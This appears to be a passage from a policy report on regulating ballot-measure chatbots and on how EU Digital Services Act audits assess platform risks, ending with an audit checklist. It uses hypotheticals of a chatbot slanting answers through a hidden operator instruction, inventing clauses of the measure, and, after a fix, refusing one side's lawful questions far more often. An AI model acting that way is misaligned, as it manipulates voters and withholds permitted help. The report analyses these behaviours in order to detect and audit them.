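The first bans chatbots from discussing the rent cap during the month before the vote. It is fairly clear, and protecting voters' free choice is a legitimate aim, but it fails on necessity. If 13% of voters in a state of a million would otherwise have asked a chatbot about the cap, 130,000 people would lose a source of answers. Even if all of them used the dishonest chatbot, a hidden instruction that shifted them by 1.9 points would move only about 2,500 votes, and a notice might prevent much of that.

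The state could justify a much narrower rule with evidence that chatbots often gave voters the wrong date or polling place and that companies could not fix this in time. The rule might require chatbots to refer questions about voting procedures to the election office. To justify banning the arguments as well, the state would have to show that disclosure and corrections had both failed and that voters could get equally good help elsewhere, which is hard to imagine for a month-long ban.

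The second rule bars an operator from instructing a chatbot to favour one side of a public vote unless the operator tells users so in the conversation. This rule should pass, because operators can easily comply and keep campaigning. The wording should also cover training a model to favour a side, or operators will move the slant from the system prompt into training. In the United States the rule would still face a compelled-speech challenge. The free-speech group FIRE argues that compelled disclosures and interference with the design of AI systems raise serious First Amendment concerns.

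The case for this rule would be weaker if users didn't notice or understand even a prominent disclosure, because the state would then be compelling speech for almost no benefit. It would also be weaker if small tenants' groups stopped offering chatbots because they feared fines, or if the authority investigated No campaigns far more often than Yes campaigns with similar instructions.

The third rule requires a chatbot to show a source for every factual claim about the measure, and would probably fail in this form. It is unclear whether a forecast of rents counts as a "factual claim", and a model that answers from its training may have no particular source to show. The state would also have trouble showing that the rule is necessary until someone has shown that links help voters catch mistakes. A narrower rule requiring a link to the official text whenever a chatbot describes what the measure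 says would probably pass, because it is clear and puts very little burden on the operator.

The results of the experiment with the invented clause could change either verdict. If links helped many more people notice the mistake, and helped equally with false claims that favoured Yes and No, the state could defend extending the duty to other claims that a public record can settle, such as current rent figures. If hardly anyone opened the links, or if people trusted false claims more because they had links, even the short version would be hard to justify.

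## Auditing the assessment

A state needs figures to justify any of these safeguards, and the ballot chatbot's operator will often supply them. An operator that hides an instruction from voters may also hide an unfavorable test result from the authority. The European Union addresses this problem by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor. Two full rounds of these audits are public, and companies began publishing the third in late 2026.

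### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company also chooses the auditor and signs the contract, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains.

Some rules limit conflicts of interest. When FTI Consulting audited the social network X in 2024, it declared that nobody on its team had done other work for X in the previous 12 months or would do so in the next 12, and that its fee did not depend on the result (X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, 2024). However, X could still hire a different auditor the following year.

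The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation:

- **Positive:** the auditor is reasonably sure that the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- **Negative:** the company did not comply.

The accountancy firm BDO explains in *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) that a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

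Whenever a conclusion is less than positive, the auditor recommends specific steps. The company must respond in an "audit implementation report", where it can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, with redactions if necessary. The European Commission can consider the results when it supervises the company, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but a bad audit carries no penalty of its own.

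Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's search function will need these audits too. X's duties began in August 2023, and its first audit became public in late 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would become public around spring 2028.

### Good marks and negative opinions

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of the 21 services that published an audit in the 2025 round received a negative overall opinion, but that 79% of the individual conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. The article uses figures from KPMG, which is itself a DSA auditor.

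These figures are compatible because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If 6% of conclusions were negative and distributed at random, a service with 50 audited obligations would have only about a 5% chance of receiving none. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion about how well a company did.

A positive opinion isn't much more informative. The pornography site Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive opinion in 2025. Yet in the first half of 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three similar sites had breached the Act, criticising their risk assessments and their reliance on users to declare their own age. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes these findings. They are not final,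 and the auditor may have examined an earlier period, but they still cast some doubt on how much a positive opinion shows.

Audits have worked better on narrow questions. Broughton Micova (2024), in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, reports that LinkedIn promised to fix its complaints process after its auditors found that it unduly restricted users' ability to complain. Meta added missing accuracy figures to its transparency reports before its audit was public. In both cases, the auditor could point to something specific that was missing.

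### How EY, Deloitte and KPMG audit systemic risk

Risks to elections and civic discourse are much harder to audit. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 audits from the first round, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. For Articles 34 and 35, which require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, the auditors mostly checked whether the company had documented a process and linked each risk to a safeguard. Most of their conclusions were positive or positive with comments.

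KPMG told AliExpress, Deloitte told Booking.com and EY told Google Search to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. In these recommendations, none of the auditors named a feature that the company should have assessed. To do so, they would have had to decide what the Digital Services Act means by a "critical" impact.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no opinion on systemic-risk duties in the first round. The group explains that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

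The stated reason for withholding the opinion is weak, because an auditor can report what it found and add that the Commission may know more. Withholding the opinion leaves the public with the least information about the companies the Commission has most reason to suspect.

### X and its two auditors

FTI did not follow this advice. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, but FTI still gave its conclusions in August 2024. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. These concerned Article 34(2), which lists the parts of a service that a company must examine, and Article 35(1), which requires safeguards.

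According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of how its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but did not provide it. FTI also gave no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents the Act requires, because it could not confirm that X had done so.

FTI also objected to how X had assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard. FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risks.

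X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These are fair reasons to delay an expensive redesign, but X did not need to wait for a Commission ruling before handing over a document it claimed to have.

X then replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO's audit covered August 2024 to June 2025 and left out ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. BDO said it could not design adequate tests because it had not received enough documentation of the Commission's reasons.

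BDO's overall opinion was still "Negative" because it could not test those ten provisions. The opinion would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of the 75 requirements in its report. For another 14, it checked only how X had designed its procedures, because nothing happened during the period that required X to use them.

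Someone who compared only the overall opinions could not tell an auditor that had found failures from one that had not looked. The new audit also left FTI's findings unresolved.

Albert thinks X chose BDO because it expected the firm to withhold its opinion. The sequence of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because companies also change auditors over price or working relationships. Among the 19 services with two rounds of audits, AliExpress changed auditors too. Whatever X's motive was, a new auditor should have to report on every recommendation its predecessor left open, which would reduce the incentive to switch auditors to avoid scrutiny.

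### Outside actors, missing figures and paperwork

Civil-society groups have reviewed the companies' own risk reports and mainly complain that companies blame outsiders for risks that their products help to create. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy-support organisations, examined what Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X wrote about elections and civic discourse. The companies concentrated on disinformation and foreign interference. They acknowledged that recommendation algorithms or advertising income might do harm, but rarely investigated the possibility.

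Ann-Kathrin Watolla of the Humboldt Institute in Berlin makes a similar point in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, quoting X's warning that "bad actors may stay a step ahead". The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent, but X's 2026 report continues the pattern by discussing such images mostly as something people make elsewhere, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The operator of the ballot chatbot could likewise write ten pages about foreign trolls without discussing its own system prompt.

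Liberties and EPD scored each company on four benchmarks, from "very weak" to "very strong". No company scored above "limited", the middle of the scale, on any benchmark. Meta's reports scored "very weak" on whether outsiders could check that safeguards work, and the other four companies' reports scored "weak".

X's total score is level with Google's and LinkedIn's, and ahead of TikTok's and Meta's. This doesn't contradict FTI's findings, because FTI examined an earlier year and had access to X itself. But a well-organised report can impress readers who can't see what is behind it.

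The benchmarks also involve some value judgments. Liberties and EPD want companies to analyse "lawful but harmful" dynamics such as polarisation. A company could measure how far its users disagree about rents, but if it treated an increase in disagreement as harm, it would be assuming that they ought to agree more.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reviewed three years of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (March 2026) concluded that none of the reports rigorously analysed how safeguards affect those rights, although Article 35 requires companies to consider this. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining which rights were most at risk. Such ratings are also hard to compare because companies use different scales.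 Watolla found that Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale.

Some of the missing figures were available elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation and reversed 247,357 decisions, or 51%. TikTok received more than 3 million complaints and restored about 43% of the items involved, while claiming that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. ECNL objects that neither company discussed these reversals in its risk report.

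However, the two TikTok figures can both be right. If a system made 100 million decisions and 98% were correct, 2 million would still be wrong, and the people affected by those errors would be the most likely to complain. An assessor therefore can't estimate a platform's error rate from complaints alone.

X made that mistake in its own favour when it estimated the accuracy of the labels it put on posts to restrict their reach. Users appealed about 2% of the labels, and X reversed 1% of those it reviewed on appeal. X took this as a sign that the labels were about 99% accurate, but 99% is the share of appeals it rejected. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, there would be 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals, and no independent reviewer had checked the other 98,000 posts.

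Auditors rarely fill these gaps. *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (Oversight Board, 2025) examined the available risk assessments and audits and found that auditors concentrated on process. One audit firm read the company's meeting notes and checked whether the company had considered the 11 sample safeguards in Article 35, but did not analyse whether it had chosen suitable ones. Auditors also paid more attention to whether safeguards were effective than to whether they were proportionate, so a filter that caught its targets could do well in an audit even if it also removed a great deal of lawful speech.

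### Reports that change with politics

Companies can also change what they claim to be assessing. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) compares the 2025 risk reports, the first since Donald Trump returned to office, with earlier ones. Several American companies had already relaxed their rules on hate speech or misinformation, in line with the new administration's demands.

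Google replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" throughout the sections Bernard reviewed. It also changed "authoritative sources" to "high-quality sources" and removed the World Health Organization from a sentence about reliable medical information. Meta renamed its "hate speech" category "hateful conduct" and added a caveat that society has no consensus on what misinformation is. LinkedIn dropped a reference to working with others through the EU's codes on disinformation and hate speech.

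TikTok, by contrast, added gender identity to a list of hate-speech categories, gave more detail about fact-checking and described its staff training on implicit bias.

Bernard infers the political motive, and he accepts that a company may have left something out to save space or because it no longer applied. Some of the new wording is arguably better. Meta is right that people disagree about what counts as misinformation, although "high-quality" is no more precise than "authoritative". The earlier wording may also have reflected pressure, since the EU had spent years urging companies to act against disinformation.

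Regulators also write for a political audience. Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) describes the first yearly report by the Commission and national regulators as partly a rebuttal to Washington. The report repeatedly defends the Act as compatible with free speech and warns that companies may moderate too much. The regulators published a second report in July 2026, according to Civility Bureau's *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks* (2026).

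An operator can lower its reported count of a contested harm by changing the definition. Suppose the ballot chatbot's operator counts "misleading claims about rents" one year and "claims that could cause serious harm" the next. The count falls by 80%, although the chatbot's answers haven't changed. An auditor who checks only whether the operator followed its own definition would pass both reports. The operator should therefore have to report counts under both definitions for a year, so that readers can see how much of the fall came from the new definition.

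### Checking process or judging speech

Suppose the operator rates the chatbot's risk to the referendum as "low". An auditor who checks only the process will ask for the minutes of the meeting, the list of risks and a manager's signature. All three may be in order while the chatbot is still following the hidden instruction.

By contrast, an auditor who judges whether the chatbot has damaged the debate would have to decide how much weight the argument about housing shortages deserves, and whether it misled the voters who believed it. That verdict would be hard to trust, because the operator is paying the auditor and the government reading the audit may support the rent cap.

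The danger will probably grow now that the audits cover the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, starting with the 2025–26 round, according to Compact. An auditor can count how many fact-checks a company displayed, but judging whether they appeared on the right posts would require an accountancy firm to decide what is true.

Judging substance is less dangerous when people agree about the harm. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year. That decision involves values because it affects adults' privacy, but FTI did not have to choose between political opinions.

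The Oversight Board proposes that auditors use the three-part test to judge companies' safeguards. The auditors would also examine a sample of individual cases, because a safeguard that seems proportionate overall can still remove posts it should leave up. An auditor of the ballot chatbot could ask whether its rule against discussing rents was clear and whether a notice would have worked instead.

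This is an improvement, because it has the auditor judge restrictions on speech rather than the speech itself. But to decide whether a restriction is necessary, the auditor still needs to know how serious the risk is. The Board also suggests that the Commission might require auditors to have expertise in human-rights law. Few accountants have it, but the audit rules already let auditors bring in outside specialists.

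### Auditing methods, data and error rates

A more promising approach is to have the auditor check how the company reached its figures, without deciding which opinions are good for voters. Parts of FTI's audit already worked this way. The audit found that X appeared to enforce its rules differently for accounts with large followings or "verified" status. An auditor can discover this without agreeing with any of the rules.

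For the ballot chatbot, the auditor would first confirm that the operator had set its definition of manipulation and its threshold before seeing any results, then repeat some of the operator's work. Suppose the operator reports manipulation in 0.4% of conversations about the measure. With users' permission, the auditor draws a random sample of 300 conversations about the measure, and human reviewers find manipulation in six, or 2%.

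If the operator's figure were right, only about 0.15% of samples this size would contain six or more cases, so the auditor can be confident that the figure is too low. But if the true rate were exactly 1%, the limit set for this chatbot, about 8% of samples would contain six or more. The auditor would therefore need a larger sample before concluding that the chatbot was over the limit.

The auditor should also measure the detector's error rates separately for Yes and No conversations, and compare the chatbot's answers with and without its system prompt. This comparison would expose the hidden instruction, which would not appear in the minutes of meetings.

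The Commission has begun to criticise risk assessments on similar grounds. Sarah K reports that it preliminarily found Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many used them. The Commission fined Temu after finding that the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own recommendations.

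A serious weakness of this approach is that a company can accurately measure something that doesn't matter. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. An auditor could confirm the number without learning how many TikTok had missed.

Someone therefore has to decide what the company should measure, and that choice is partly political. Companies now have a large say in it. X was responsible for "developing benchmarks, as needed" for its own audit, and BDO warned that different acceptable benchmarks can give materially different results. For a referendum, both campaigns could approve the list of measures before testing starts. They would probably agree to test for invented clauses and hidden instructions, and the auditor could leave out any measure they didn't agree on.

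### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to this kind of checking. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. These evaluators work with the model, whereas a DSA auditor might read only what the company wrote about it.

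A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a good deal for assessments of manipulation. Many specialists can test whether a model writes working malware, but a persuasion experiment may need thousands of participants. A company that offered too little time or money could truthfully report that nobody suitable had applied.

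The Code also does less than the Digital Services Act to inform the public. Its signatories report to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code doesn't require a yearly published audit with a conclusion on each duty, as the Act does. Under both, the company chooses who examines it.

Neither system would necessarily cover the ballot chatbot's operator, so an authority that wants to audit the chatbot would have to ask for evidence about the finished product.

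### A checklist for assessing a language model

The checklist below is for an auditor, journalist or regulator deciding whether to believe a company's assessment. None of the items requires an opinion on rents.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The product tested | Model version, system prompt and search settings | The company tested the bare model, or a version it has since replaced |
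| The definition of harm | The written definition, with examples that both campaigns accept | "Misleading" or "harmful to debate", with no further explanation |
| The threshold | A dated document from before the tests | The company set or moved the threshold after seeing results |
| The company's own part in the risk | Results with and without the company's instructions | The report discusses only trolls and foreign states |
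| The effect on people | Control group, sample size, margin of error and number of issues tested | A headline percentage with nothing to compare it with |
| The detector | Human checks of flagged and unflagged conversations, separately for each side | One accuracy figure, or rejected appeals counted as correct decisions |
| Equal treatment | Results with the sides swapped | Tests of only one side |
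| The safeguards | Measurements before and after, and milder options tried | A long list of safeguards with no results |
| Lawful speech | The log described below | No log, or no entries after a year of updates |
| Outside advice | What critics on each side asked for, and what the company changed | A list of conferences attended |
| Changes since last year | Old and new definitions applied to the same data | A risk disappears when its name changes |
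| The auditor | Open recommendations, and the reason for any change of auditor | The new audit never mentions the old findings |

A company can fail one item and still have a sound assessment, for example if an urgent fix left no time to consult critics. But an auditor who can't find out which product the company tested, or how often its detector is wrong, has no basis for a positive conclusion on anything that depends on that information.

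The log of effects on lawful speech needs the most explanation, because hardly any company keeps a public one. Chatbot users have no removed posts to appeal about, so the operator has to look for lost speech by testing. For each safeguard or model update, the log should record:

- what changed, when, and which risk the change was meant to reduce;
- who asked for it, including any official who called or wrote;
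- how many lawful requests from each side the chatbot refused or dodged, before and after;
- any complaints, and how many of them turned out to be justified;
- which milder option the company considered, and why it was not enough;
- when the company will review the change.

Suppose the operator updates the ballot chatbot on 3 March to stop it inventing clauses. It sends the chatbot 200 lawful requests from supporters of each side before and after the update. Refusals rise from 4 to 6 for Yes supporters and from 4 to 22 for No supporters. The operator finds that the chatbot now avoids any question containing the word "shortage", narrows the fix, and records a week later that refusals have fallen to 5 for Yes supporters and 6 for No supporters. An auditor can send the same requests and check whether the refusal counts match.

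The log would contain test requests and totals, so it would not expose what any voter had asked. The operator could reasonably withhold a request that shows people how to get round a safeguard, but that reason would not apply to the refusal counts. Companies may prefer to keep such figures private. Bernard found, for example, that X still extensively redacted the moderation figures in its risk report.
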